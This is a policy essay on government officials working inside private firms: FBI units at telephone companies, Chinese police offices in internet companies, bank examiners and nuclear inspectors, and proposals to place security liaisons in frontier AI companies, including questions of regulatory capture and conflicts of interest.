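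Jerrold Nadler, who chaired the hearing, complained that the FBI had departed from an assurance to Congress without telling the committee. Caproni had testified in 2007 that the FBI would destroy any records not relevant to an authorised investigation. In practice, it first looked for a valid subpoena or national security letter. If it found none, it checked whether an open investigation could justify a new one. If not, it kept the records if there had been a real emergency when it received them. The inspector general considered this reasonable in a situation that the FBI should never have created, and Nadler did not dispute that. But the procedure also let the FBI keep some records for reasons that nobody had written down when it obtained them.

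### Police offices in Chinese internet companies

In China, by contrast, police officers moved into companies. On 4 August 2015 the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the country's police, met major internet companies and presented security measures that included "internet police" for websites, according to USITO's *MPS Seeks to Embed "Internet Police" Within Companies in China*. USITO represents American technology companies in China.

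Chen Zhimin, a vice minister, said the new offices would help police "catch criminal behaviour online at the earliest possible point", according to the Centre for China Analysis and Strategy, an Indian research organisation. Security Sales & Integration's *China Unveils Plans to Establish ‘Security Offices’ Inside Internet Companies* (2015) reported that the officers would also help important companies defend themselves against cyberattacks.

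*China is making a massive new move to censor the Internet* (Chew, 2015) reported that the crimes the officers were to look for included fraud and the "spreading of rumors". Fraud is a crime almost everywhere, and many users would welcome help against it, but looking for rumours means monitoring what ordinary people write, and the police can treat inconvenient news as a rumour before anyone has established whether it is true. Later that month, China's legislature made it a crime to spread false reports of disasters, epidemics and similar dangers online, with a maximum sentence of seven years.

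Some companies already had police offices before the announcement, although many foreign news reports described the offices as new. In September 2014 one website was already showing visitors its police unit and introducing the officer who worked there, according to China Media Project's *Putting China's cyberpolice in context* (2015). Global Voices' *China Steps Up Internet Surveillance With “Cybersecurity Police Stations” at Major Websites* (2015) dates the practice to 2006. The announcement is better understood as a plan to extend and formalise this practice.

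Much less is public about how the Chinese police offices work. Global Voices reported that officers at company headquarters acted once the company had identified a suspected offence, and that nobody outside knew exactly which technical tools they used. The most important unknown is whether officers could search customer data themselves or had to ask an employee, and whether they had to do so in writing. The available evidence therefore does not show that they did the same things as the FBI unit. The American abuses are known in such detail only because an inspector general could question the staff and read their emails, and no Chinese body has published anything similar about the police offices.

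### China's later inspection rules

China's Cybersecurity Law, in force since June 2017, gave the police clearer powers over internet companies. It requires network operators to give technical support and assistance to police and state security agencies that are protecting national security or investigating crimes.

Detailed rules on police inspections of internet companies took effect in November 2018. On-site inspections required at least two officers, who had to show police identification and a written notice from a police authority at county level or above. They could enter offices and machine rooms, question the managers responsible for security, and read and copy information relevant to the inspection. Police could also test a company's systems remotely for weaknesses, after announcing the time and scope of the tests.

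The police inspected ordinary security measures, such as protection against viruses and intrusions. They also checked whether the company kept records of its users' identities and activity, blocked prohibited content, and gave the police the assistance the law requires. An inspection could therefore help protect users from criminals while also making it easier for the state to identify them.

The rules included some safeguards. Officers had to keep personal information and trade secrets confidential, use what they learned only to protect network security, and make a written record of each inspection, which is more formal than a request on a Post-it note. However, the police issued the inspection notice themselves, without going to a court, and could penalise a company that refused to cooperate. The rules also covered only inspections, not the everyday requests that an officer permanently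 stationed at a company might make to its staff.

### The allegation about India and Twitter

A government could also try to place someone inside a company without admitting it. Peiter Zatko, Twitter's head of security until the company dismissed him in January 2022, alleged in a whistleblower complaint to US authorities later that year that India's government had forced Twitter to employ at least one government agent. He said Twitter's weak internal controls would have given such an agent access to large amounts of sensitive user data.

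Twitter called the complaint a false narrative full of inaccuracies. According to Indian press reports, its representatives also denied the claim about India before an Indian parliamentary committee. The Washington Post reported that another person familiar with the matter thought the employee was probably an agent. No public evidence has confirmed or refuted the allegation.

Indian rules from 2021 complicate the matter by requiring large social media companies to employ several people who live in India, including a contact person whom the police can reach at any hour. These employees work for the company and are not government agents, but a government that can threaten them with prosecution may have considerable influence over them. If Zatko's allegation is true, the arrangement in India was worse than the FBI's, because the telephone companies knew who worked in the shared office, had agreed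 to it, and could have told their employees to insist on proper paperwork.

### Why sharing an office weakens formal requests

An official who helps a company stop fraud or hacking needs to know about suspicious accounts, and the same information is useful for investigating the people who own them. If one person does both jobs, or the two people who do them sit together, investigators can easily ask for customer information without a formal request.

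A written request is slow, but it requires the official to state a legal reason and specify exactly which records the investigation needs. A company lawyer who does not know the official or work alongside them can then review it. If the lawyer thinks it goes too far, the company can refuse and let a court decide. Even if nobody objects, an inspector can find the document years later.

A spoken request to a colleague removes most of this, because it leaves no document for the employee to send to the company's lawyers or for a court to review. It is also much harder for an employee to tell a friendly colleague, who may be trying to stop a bombing, to come back with the right form than for a company to reject a letter from a government department.

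The first of two good objections to blaming the shared office is that the real causes were poor training and supervision. The New York office's record partly supports this, since the office obtained proper subpoenas at first even though the telephone company's analyst already worked there. But it later replaced them with exigent letters, so good habits did not last without someone to enforce them. Some of the abuses also required physical closeness, since an FBI agent cannot glance at a screen in a telephone company's building across the country.

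The second objection is that delay can cost lives, which is true and is why the law has an exception for emergencies. But an agent can describe an emergency in a short message, and a company can have a lawyer on duty at night to answer it. The shared office saved time mainly by letting people skip the explanation that protects customers.

The best safeguard is to separate security work from requests for customer records. An official placed in a company to help with its security should have no access to those records and should not be allowed to ask for them. A different part of the government should send requests to the company's legal department, and each request should be logged where an outside inspector can read it. This would sometimes be inconvenient, because the security official may be the first to notice that an account belongs to a dangerous person, but the official could still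 tell investigators that they should request the records.

The same separation would make sense at AI companies, which hold records of what their customers type, often including medical, legal and family details. It is especially important when the partner is an agency such as the NSA, which both collects intelligence and protects networks.

### Differences in law and remedy

American law bans disclosure unless the government shows that an exception applies. The telephone companies therefore had a right to refuse exigent letters but did not use it. Chinese law, by contrast, requires companies to assist the police. A company can ask the police to follow their own procedures, but it has much less legal ground for refusing outright, so a police office on its premises removes less protection than the American arrangement did. The office still matters because it makes requests easier to make and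 harder to delay.

The American protection also has gaps. When the FBI saw a draft of the 2010 report, it argued for the first time that companies could voluntarily hand over certain call records without legal process, even when there was no emergency. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions guide the executive branch, agreed that this was lawful in some circumstances, but the details are classified. The FBI said it did not currently intend to use the full extent of this power, but Fine urged Congress to examine it because it lacked the oversight that accompanies national security letters. The power would be especially risky in a shared office, where company employees who feel part of the team are likely to volunteer a great deal.

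American customers can seek damages for unlawful disclosures from a company that knowingly or intentionally broke the law, and from the government if the violation was wilful. But someone who never learns that the FBI looked at their records cannot bring a case, and companies have a defence if they relied in good faith on a government request. The Justice Department declined to prosecute anyone over the exigent letters, and at the time of the hearing the FBI was still considering whether to discipline staff.

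An independent investigation was the remedy that worked. Congress had required the inspector general to review the FBI's use of national security letters, and the review revealed the exigent letters to the public and ended the practice, which by then had gone on for more than three years.

In China, companies and individuals can challenge many administrative decisions in court, including police fines. The courts generally do not accept challenges to steps the police take in a criminal investigation, and the police do not need a judge's warrant to collect evidence from a company. A person can complain to the police and then to the prosecutors, who are supposed to supervise the police. The Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, also applies to state bodies and limits them to the data their legal duties require. But the police, prosecutors and courts all answer to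 the Communist Party, so a customer who objects to what an officer has seen has no independent body to appeal to.

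## Resident examiners in banks and resident inspectors in nuclear plants

Large American banks and nuclear power plants also have government officials working on their premises, but their job is to supervise the company under published rules. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has cited bank supervision as a precedent for placing outsiders in AI companies. The record in banking is unusually detailed because economists have measured the effects of supervision, auditors have looked for signs of regulatory capture, and one examiner secretly recorded colleagues.

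### How examiners supervise the largest banks

Two agencies do most of this work. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), part of the Treasury, supervises national banks. It has stationed examiners in large ones since 1986, according to American Banker's *OCC Slow to Address Risks Posed by Large Banks*. The Federal Reserve, the central bank, supervises the companies that own banks, mainly through its regional Reserve Banks. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York (New York Fed) covers most of Wall Street.

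In March 2018 the OCC had about 720 examiners for 20 large banks, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Large Bank Supervision* (2019). An examiner-in-charge leads the team at each bank, and smaller groups follow particular risks, such as trading or the treatment of customers. Some teams work from OCC offices and others inside the bank. In late 2017, 517 examiners, about 65% of the large-bank force, worked inside banks, according to Financial Advisor's *Plan to Stop Banks From Seducing Regulators Dies Under Trump*. They had their own office space, which prevented most casual contact with bankers.

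Much of the daily work is meetings and reading. Federal Reserve examiners regularly meet the bank's managers and read the internal reports those managers use to run the business, according to GAO's *Large Bank Supervision* (2017). If something worries them, they can examine one activity in depth, such as how the bank approves loans. They also take part in "horizontal" examinations, which compare several banks on the same subject. Federal law requires the OCC to examine each bank fully, on site, at least once a year. At large banks, the OCC does this through a series of smaller examinations.

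Officials outside the resident team check its conclusions before they become final. At the Federal Reserve, the team recommends an annual rating for the bank and a national committee decides. At the OCC, senior managers and specialists review the team's findings before the agency sends them to the bank.

The agency most often responds to a problem with a "matter requiring attention", an informal, confidential written instruction to the bank's directors and managers to correct it. If they fail, the agency can issue a public order, impose a fine or restrict the bank's growth and dividends. In the worst cases, the OCC can put a bank into receivership, where a government-appointed receiver takes it over and winds it up.

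### How inspectors supervise nuclear plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began posting resident inspectors at power plants in the late 1970s and expanded the programme after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in 1979. Each operating plant normally has at least two, who live nearby and work there full-time.

Under federal regulations (title 10, section 50.70), a nuclear plant's owner must give resident inspectors a rent-free office where nobody can see or overhear them. Once inspectors pass the usual identity, security and radiation checks, the owner must give them "immediate unfettered access", equivalent to that of regular employees. Staff may not warn one another that an inspector has arrived or is on the way, unless the inspector asks them to.

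A typical day starts in the control room, where an inspector reads the overnight logs and asks which equipment is out of service. The inspector may then attend the plant's morning planning meeting and look through employees' problem reports, and might spend the rest of the day watching a pump test or checking a repair. Specialists from the NRC's regional offices visit to cover subjects such as radiation protection.

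Residents report to a manager in the regional office and do not run the plant or give orders to its operators. The NRC grades their findings by safety significance, from green through white and yellow to red, and a plant with serious findings gets more inspections. The agency can also fine the owner or order a reactor to shut down. An inspector can normally stay at one plant for no more than seven years.

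### Entry, reporting and penalties

These postings are supervision partly because officials have a legal right of entry. A bank or nuclear operator cannot end its supervisors' posting, whereas a company that hosts a Defense Department official on a talent exchange can send that person home at any time.

Second, both sides have duties to report. A nuclear operator must notify the NRC within an hour of declaring an emergency, and within four or eight hours of many lesser events. Banks must by law give the New York Fed any information or document it requests. OCC policy requires a formal letter to the bank whenever ongoing supervision produces a significant finding, so examiners have less freedom than an adviser would to settle a serious problem privately.

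Third, bank and nuclear supervisors can impose costly penalties on firms that delay fixing problems. The cleared staff at Huawei's evaluation centre found serious flaws year after year, but nobody there could stop an operator from installing the equipment.

Supervisors can still be helpful. An examiner who has seen how several banks control a risk can tell one of them that it is behind the others. But the bank cannot take this advice and refuse the inspection.

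### Evidence that supervision reduces risk

The effect of supervision is hard to measure because examiners spend the most time on the banks that worry them, so simply comparing banks that get more and less supervision could make supervision look harmful. Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2016), in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, used the Federal Reserve's geography to get around this problem.

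The Federal Reserve divides the country into 12 districts, whose boundaries date from 1913. At the end of 2014, the largest bank in the New York district had $2.6 trillion in assets, while the largest in the St Louis district had $26 billion. A $26 billion bank was therefore the top priority by size in St Louis but would have been far down the list in New York. The study made use of this difference in three steps:

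1. It defined the top banks in each district as the five largest, plus any others with assets within 25% of the fifth bank's.
2. It checked examiners' own records of their hours from 2006 to 2014. The top banks received more than twice as many hours as their size, complexity, performance and risk ratings would predict.
3. It matched top banks with similar banks in other districts that were not near the top, and compared how they performed.

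Bad loans made up a 15–25% smaller share of the top banks' lending, and their earnings were steadier. The reduction in risk was greatest in downturns, when bank failures do the most damage. Hirtle and colleagues estimate that 20% more supervisory hours reduced earnings volatility by 9–10%, which made a bank safer by about as much as an extra 1.5 to 2 percentage points of capital would.

The extra safety seems to have cost the top banks little, since they were no less profitable and did not grow significantly more slowly. The evidence on shareholders' returns is less settled. An early summary by Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2016) reported that lower risk came with correspondingly lower stock returns, but the 2019 revision of the paper found no meaningful difference. *Bank Supervision*, a wider review of research by Hirtle and Kovner, concludes that more intensive supervision reduces risk-taking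 but that economists agree less about its costs.

The matched-bank study measures attention, counting an hour spent on a bank the same whether the examiner works inside it or in a government office. It excludes the very largest banks, which have the biggest dedicated teams, because no other district had a similar bank to match them with. It cannot show which of the examiners' actions reduced risk, or whether some examiners were better than others. All three economists worked for the New York Fed, which had an interest in the answer, although the *Journal of Finance* published the study in 2020.

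Hirtle and colleagues cite two other studies that bear more directly on physical presence. Both found that banks became riskier and less profitable after supervisors closed local offices. This suggests that distance matters, but an office in the same city might work as well as one inside the bank.

A similar comparison would be very difficult for nuclear power, because every operating plant has resident inspectors. Those inspectors can miss a serious danger. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten through about six inches of steel on top of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining. NRC inspectors had known of warning signs, such as acid deposits and clogged filters, but had not recognised what they meant. Even with free access to a plant, inspectors depend heavily on records kept by its staff. The NRC later fined the owner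 of Davis-Besse $5.45 million, partly for giving the agency inaccurate information.

### The Beim report on the New York Fed

In 2009 William Dudley, president of the New York Fed, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to study the lessons of the financial crisis. Beim (2014) told the Senate that this was the second such review the New York Fed had requested. Beim and eight senior staff interviewed dozens of employees and were free to ask anything, because the report was supposed to stay confidential. It became public in 2011, when a commission investigating the crisis released it with hundreds of other documents.

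According to ProPublica, Beim found that examiners were afraid to contradict their bosses and that managers watered down findings to reach consensus. Specialists complained that the teams assigned to particular banks tried to control access to those banks. One supervisor told Beim, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Beim refused senior officials' request to delete the remark.

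Beim later described the problem to Congress as weak capture, meaning that the New York Fed deferred to banks and did not strictly enforce its requirements. Most people want to get on with those they see every day, so even an examiner who would never take a bribe can hesitate to spoil a working relationship.

### Carmen Segarra's recordings

Beim had recommended hiring experts who would speak up. The New York Fed hired specialists including Carmen Segarra, a lawyer with more than 13 years' experience in compliance, and placed her at Goldman Sachs in late 2011. Segarra secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings and conversations. Michael Silva, who led the Fed's team at Goldman, fired her after seven months. ProPublica and the radio programme This American Life published excerpts from the recordings in September 2014.

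The first dispute in the recordings concerned a deal with the Spanish bank Santander. For a $40 million fee, Goldman agreed to hold shares in Santander's Brazilian subsidiary for a few years, which reduced the capital Santander needed. Silva considered the deal "legal but shady". Segarra found a clause that seemed to require the New York Fed's agreement, but a Goldman executive said the clause was only for the firm's own benefit, and the examiners dropped the matter. Afterwards one of them worried that tough questions might discourage Goldman from disclosing such deals. Goldman had volunteered this one, but it was legally required to answer any question the examiners asked.

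The second dispute was over Segarra's conclusion that Goldman had no firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest. Silva pointed out that the firm's code of conduct had a section on them, and urged Segarra to say instead that Goldman had the basic pieces of a policy and must dramatically improve it. Segarra refused, but offered to accept being overruled after she submitted the finding, and Silva fired her a week later.

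The New York Fed (2014) said it "categorically rejects" the allegations about its supervision. It said it had dismissed Segarra purely for poor performance, that she had never been an examiner before and that senior staff had taken her concerns seriously. It also pointed to its reforms since 2011, including dedicated teams of 12 to 40 people for each large firm, and said it rotated staff regularly and had a hotline and an ombudsman for raising concerns. A judge dismissed Segarra's lawsuit without ruling on whether the New York Fed had retaliated against her. Goldman said it had long had a comprehensive approach to conflicts of interest, but it changed its policy after the recordings came out.

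Robert Hockett, a Cornell law professor who had often consulted for the New York Fed, argued that the recordings did not in themselves confirm capture, according to Newswise's *Secret NY Fed Recordings Do Not Confirm Bank Regulator Capture*. That seems right. The recordings show a good deal of caution, but the published excerpts contain no evidence that Goldman offered anyone a job or a favour, and Segarra's colleagues had some reason to find her abrupt.

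The recordings also give some reason to doubt the theory that examiners become lenient because they work inside the bank. Silva, who had an office at Goldman, initially wanted to be tougher over Santander, but said that the New York Fed's general counsel had "reined me in". In the second dispute, a colleague on the Goldman team first mentioned the code of conduct, but Silva told Segarra that the New York Fed's lawyers had decided it counted as a policy. The lawyers would presumably have given the same advice if the team had worked in another building.

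### What the auditors found

GAO's 2017 review of the Federal Reserve listed five factors that make regulatory capture more likely: dependence on banks for information, movement of staff between agencies and banks, a shared outlook, funding from the supervised firms, and political pressure. Only the shared outlook, and perhaps the movement of staff, depends much on whether examiners work inside the bank.

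The Federal Reserve told GAO that it had policies to limit the risks when staff moved to or from the industry, but it did not systematically collect the employment data it needed to apply them. GAO made six recommendations, and the Federal Reserve neither agreed nor disagreed with them.

The 2019 review of the OCC was more critical. Examination teams did not have to record the internal discussions or conversations with banks that led to important decisions, and they had to delete drafts of key documents. If a manager softened a finding under pressure from a bank, an investigator might see only the final version. The OCC replied that early drafts served little purpose and made useful information harder to find, according to American Banker's *OCC needs better processes for avoiding regulatory capture*. That is a reasonable objection to keeping every draft, but the agency could keep only the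 first and last versions of each finding, with a note explaining the changes.

The OCC also judged its own risk of capture only by the tone of its press coverage and how often examiners moved between banks. Neither would reveal an examiner who had been too lenient. The OCC agreed with one of GAO's nine recommendations and disagreed with five.

These reviews found weaknesses in the agencies' defences against capture, which does not prove that any examiners were captured. But without records of drafts, conversations and later jobs, the agencies would struggle to identify any who were.

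### Rotation

The regional Reserve Banks move the managers of their supervisory teams to another firm every five years. The OCC does the same with its examiners-in-charge and rotates the team leads below them every ten years. But a team lead can satisfy this rule by moving to a different subject at the same bank, so someone could spend 20 years there. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which also supervises banks, did not require its case managers for large banks to rotate, according to American Banker's *FDIC should rotate bank examiners to prevent 'capture'*, which cites a 2024 GAO report.

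The agency loses knowledge when it rotates examiners. An examiner who has spent five years at a bank knows which reports are reliable and which managers avoid questions. A newcomer has to learn this, often from the bank itself, and GAO also lists dependence on the bank for information as a cause of capture. Rotation also disrupts the lives of nuclear inspectors, who usually have to move house because plants are far apart.

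The best compromise is to rotate decision-makers and stagger their moves, so that each new leader joins experienced staff. The OCC roughly does this by setting different limits for leaders and team leads, but it should close the loophole that lets a team lead stay at the same bank.

### Moving examiners out of the bank

In December 2013 the OCC (2013) published a review by current and former supervisors from Australia, Canada and Singapore, led by a former official of the International Monetary Fund. The reviewers recommended moving examiners from individual banks to shared OCC offices where feasible. In their summary, they argue that examiners would then share more information and that scarce specialists could cover several banks, but they do not mention regulatory capture.

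The OCC announced plans to reduce the number of examiners in banks, but the number rose from 430 in 2015 to 517 in 2017. In December 2017 Joseph Otting, a former banker in his second week as head of the agency, abandoned the plans as "not practical", partly because of the price of office space in Manhattan and the time examiners would waste travelling between offices. Otting said rotation and other reforms already protected against capture. Senate Democrats, including Sherrod Brown and Elizabeth Warren, said leaving examiners in the banks would make them more likely to sympathise with the executives they supervised, according to BloombergQuint's *Trump Watchdog's Reversal on Bank Oversight Ripped by Democrats*.

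Federal Reserve officials, by contrast, told GAO in 2017 that they were increasingly moving staff off bank premises, partly to prevent examiners from adopting the banks' outlook. Bank staff can send documents to an examiner in any building, so examiners who move out mainly lose the chance to learn things informally, such as by noticing that a risk manager has stopped attending meetings or hearing a worried employee in the corridor. They lose less if the bank already keeps them on a separate floor. Nuclear inspectors would lose much more by moving off-site, because they have to see and hear the machinery.

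Some evidence suggests that supervision can improve without moving examiners out of banks. In a follow-up review that the OCC (2016) published, reviewers judged the agency's supervision of large and midsize banks more effective than three years earlier, although most large-bank examiners still worked inside banks. The reviewers relied on documents and interviews and did not measure whether the banks had become safer.

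### Separate reporting lines

An agency can also make capture less useful to a bank by giving decisions to people who do not work with the bank every day. The Federal Reserve does this for ratings through its national committee. At the OCC, examiners who disagree with their bosses can appeal, and an ombudsman outside the supervisory chain may investigate. These appeals are not anonymous, but the OCC forbids retaliation.

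A second reporting line delays findings and dilutes them. Beim blamed weak findings on layers of consensus, and a second line adds another layer. Segarra answered both to specialist managers and to Silva, and specialists at other banks complained that they did not know who had the final say over their recommendations. Reviewers should be able to overrule an examiner, but they should have to leave the original finding on file and explain why they rejected it. Segarra offered to work on much the same terms.

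### Cooling-off periods

Federal law bars a bank's senior examiner from taking a paid job with that bank for a year after leaving the agency. The ban applies to examiners who held the role for at least two months of their final year, and violators can be fined up to $250,000. The ban does not prevent them from joining a rival bank.

A longer or broader ban would remove more temptation but make recruitment harder, because agencies want people who understand banking, and many of those people expect to work in a bank again. Agencies also need to know where departing employees go next. In 2020 GAO found that the FDIC did not collect this information, according to Reg Report's *Report outlines risks of ‘regulatory capture’* (2020). The FDIC therefore could not easily tell which examiners' recent work should be reviewed again.

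Cooling-off periods don't cover people still in their posts. American Banker's *Fed faulted for failing to do more to prevent regulatory capture* mentions a Goldman employee who admitted illegally obtaining confidential documents from a friend who worked at the New York Fed at the time.

### Changes in 2025 and 2026

Bank supervision has become lighter since 2025. In October 2025, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told staff that the supervision and regulation division in Washington would shrink by about 30% by the end of 2026. The regional Reserve Banks employ the examiners who work with individual banks, but the Washington division oversees them and helps decide ratings, so the cut weakens one of the checks on capture.

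In November 2025 the Federal Reserve published principles that tell examiners to concentrate on material financial risks and spend less time on procedures and documentation. The OCC and FDIC had proposed a similar limit on matters requiring attention a month earlier. Supporters argue that examiners had buried banks in paperwork while missing obvious dangers, such as the bond losses that helped bring down Silicon Valley Bank in 2023. But poor procedures are often the first sign of trouble, and an examiner who has to wait until the financial danger is clear may act too late.

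Nuclear inspection is also under pressure to become less burdensome. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to rewrite its regulations within 18 months, and to revise its system for overseeing reactors to "reduce unnecessary burdens". The order does not abolish resident inspectors, but they spend much of their time on a standard programme of inspections. If the NRC shortens that programme, residents could keep their offices and unfettered access but check much less of the plant.

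## Government security specialists inside frontier AI companies: directives and proposals

American security officials need a frontier AI company's consent to work inside it, because they have no legal right of entry comparable to the one bank examiners and nuclear inspectors have at the firms they supervise. In June 2026 President Trump told several agencies to offer these companies security help, which the companies can refuse.

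The instruction is section 4(c) of NSPM-11, the memorandum on AI and national security that the White House issued on 5 June. It gave the secretaries of war and energy, the director of national intelligence and the director of the NSA 120 days, until 3 October, to develop partnerships with "willing" companies. The NSA was to work through its AI Security Center. The partnerships may include:

- threat intelligence
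- joint red-team exercises, in which specialists play the part of attackers
- help with vetting staff
- joint research on security problems that companies cannot solve alone
- better physical and cyber protection for data centres
- technical support like that which defence contractors receive

Section 4(c) does not mention stationing officials in companies. Its list only gives examples, so it does not rule this out, but agencies could provide everything listed from their own offices or on short visits. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research organisation RAND, describes how the NSA already gives defence contractors threat intelligence and tests their networks for weaknesses free of charge.

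The memorandum singles out "malicious distillation attacks", in which someone sends a model huge numbers of questions and uses the answers to train an imitation. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused actors based mostly in China of doing this through proxy accounts, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). An embedded official would add little against these attacks, because they are carried out remotely and the company's own engineers can see the traffic better than a visitor can. The engineers mostly need to know who is behind the accounts and whether rivals have seen the same ones, which an agency can tell them by telephone.

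### No announced partnerships or placements

No agency seems to have announced a partnership under section 4(c) or said it has placed an official in an AI company. In late August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said "a lot of conversations" were happening with industry, especially frontier companies. He named none of the companies and talked mainly about the NSA's wish to use their models, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026).

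Some cooperation predates the memorandum. Kristina Walter, who ran the NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, told The Washington Times (2024) that it was forming a few select partnerships with important AI companies. The AI Security Center, which is part of the Collaboration Center, works from NSA premises. It now has a new name, and its public page, NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center*, lists no partner companies and no officials posted to them.

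The public agreements cover model testing, not protection against spies. In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed such agreements with the Commerce Department's testing centre, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Agencies have also issued public warnings. On 8 September the NSA (2026), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the main civilian cyber agency, published an advisory about Chinese distillation campaigns.

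On 4 October, the day after the deadline, Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies and others. CISA had no visible part in it, as Geller (2026) reported in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*. The task force could help companies by making clear whom to contact in government, or it could just add to the number of offices contacting them.

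The lack of announcements is weak evidence that no government official has been placed in a company. NSPM-11 ordered a classified annex, and both the government and the companies would have reasons to keep a posting quiet. In the arrangements that have become public, companies supply staff to the government, with Anthropic engineers working at the NSA and OpenAI promising cleared engineers to help the Defense Department.

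Britain also does not seem to place officials in AI companies. The AI Security Institute, part of the science department, tests leading developers' models by agreement. In 2025 the government signed non-binding memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI on subjects such as research, public services and computing infrastructure. The NCSC brings in AI specialists through Industry 100 but has published no scheme for sending its own people to AI companies.

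### What RAND's study asks of officials

Mitch and colleagues studied seven American security regimes, including those for nuclear plants and chemical factories, and interviewed people from government and industry. They set out four approaches for AI, ranging from compulsory standards to voluntary cooperation. The voluntary approach is closest to section 4(c) and gives government staff four main tasks.

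First, one agency would act as the main contact for AI companies. The study's interviewees said that official information was sometimes irrelevant or impossible to act on, and that the number of agency contacts was confusing. The study suggests that CISA or the NSA may suit this work better than the Commerce Department's centre. The "liaison" it proposes is an agency that companies can contact, not an official placed in each company.

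Second, officials would give some company staff security clearances, or write "tearlines", versions of a secret report that leave out anything that could reveal its source. Cleared staff would learn more but would need access to a secure room.

Third, government red teams would test the companies' defences. These teams can copy the methods of foreign intelligence services because they have read classified reports about them. They can also spend longer on a test. One CISA team spent eight months attacking a federal agency's network, while commercial tests usually last two or three. The study suggests starting with "purple team" exercises, in which the attackers work openly with the company's defenders, because companies may not want officials testing their networks unannounced.

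Fourth, the government would help to vet staff, in one of three ways:

1. It could grant clearances to people in sensitive jobs, even if they do no government work. Only US citizens would qualify.
2. It could investigate people without granting a clearance and share its findings with the company, which would decide what to do. This might work for foreign nationals but would need new legal powers.
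3. It could check names against security databases and tell the company only whether each person had passed.

None of this requires an official to be stationed in a company. Even the strictest of the four approaches, a law with penalties, provides for in-person inspections and government attack tests, not resident inspectors. The study rates voluntary cooperation lowest for security because it helps only companies that take part, and only in areas they choose.

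### What the Institute for Progress and the companies want

A more ambitious plan from the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, proposes two to three years of urgent work to develop defences that could stop attacks by even the most capable states, a standard known as Security Level 5. The United States would not have to use all these defences at once, but they would be ready if AI became critical to national security.

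The plan's most demanding proposal is quarterly "live-fire" exercises led by the NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA. Their staff would try to break in physically, trick employees and use zero-day exploits, which attack software flaws still unknown to the maker. They would also test what a rogue employee could do with a genuine login. The company would have to fix serious weaknesses quickly.

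Other officials would design staff screening, advise on access controls and develop better ways to check the companies' software. Intelligence agencies would set up a dedicated effort to detect threats to AI systems, report on them regularly and speed up clearances for key people in the industry.

The plan also calls for government-owned data centres, which companies and the state would run together at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. This proposal comes closest to having officials and company staff work side by side, though it would move the models into a government building instead of placing officials in company offices.

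In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI made narrower requests, which concerned information and did not include hosting a government official. Anthropic asked for faster clearances, for classified and unclassified channels, and for "systematic collaboration" with intelligence agencies, as Mitch and colleagues report. OpenAI suggested the Commerce Department's centre as a point of contact.

Agencies sometimes send unhelpful warnings, probably in part because they do not know how a particular company stores its weights or which of its suppliers matter. All these proposals share this problem, and an embedded liaison could still solve it. Someone who works at the company every day would know these details and could ask the agency precise questions. But a liaison who visits weekly and has a secure telephone could learn much of this with far less access to the company's secrets. It would be sensible to start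 with visits, and to embed the liaison only if they can name warnings that arrived too late or made no sense because they were not based at the company.

### Hiring former officials instead

AI companies already get some of this help by hiring former government employees. In August 2025 OpenAI made Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, its head of corporate security. It has also hired from the CIA, and its board includes Paul Nakasone, a former head of the NSA. Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its own staff. Its national security advisory council includes David Cohen, who was twice deputy director of the CIA. Constantin gives these details, drawing mostly on the Financial Times.

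Former officials know how foreign services recruit people, what suspicious travel looks like and which office to call. Because the company is their only employer, it can show them whatever it chooses without a three-party agreement. They are probably more useful than serving officials for everyday work, such as deciding who may enter a building.

Former agency staff cannot supply current classified information, because they lose access to the agency's files when they leave, and a clearance held for a new job covers only what that job requires. Someone who left in 2024 may know exactly how a foreign intelligence service worked at that time but know nothing about its attempt to recruit an engineer last month.

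Former officials cannot release secrets on their own authority. They remain bound by the secrecy agreements they signed, and an old colleague who passes them classified information as a favour may be committing a crime. A serving liaison can read current reports but doesn't automatically have the authority to share them, because the agency that produced a report normally controls its release. A placement therefore needs someone at the agency who can approve a tearline (a less classified version of a report that can be shared more widely) within hours. Otherwise the specialist would not be allowed to share relevant intelligence with the company.

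Each counterintelligence officer an AI company hires from the government also leaves the agency with one fewer to send to the rest of the industry.

### The NSA as protector, customer and judge

The NSA would be an awkward choice to provide a liaison because it also buys AI models and judges how dangerous they are. An executive order of 2 June 2026 created a voluntary scheme for developers to give the government access to "covered frontier models" for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. The NSA's director decides which models are covered, using a classified test of their hacking ability. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) notes that the same director sets the standard and makes the final decision.

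The order forbids compulsory licensing, so developers can refuse to hand over a model, but the assessment is mandatory and the government need not tell them the result, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026). Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, told developers "You can't decline the label" in a post on X.

The NSA is also a customer, and Kosiba said in August that it wants "access to all the models." Defense One, citing The New York Times, reported that the agency was using Anthropic's Mythos to test the defences of US military networks and to see how well the model could find weaknesses in networks in China, Russia, North Korea and Iran.

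These three jobs can conflict. A liaison who learns that a company badly needs revenue could help the NSA negotiate a lower price. If a model finds a flaw in widely used software, the company will probably want the software's maker to fix it, while an agency that spies on foreign networks may want to keep the flaw secret. And a company that has refused to sell to the NSA may wonder whether its next model will get a fair assessment.

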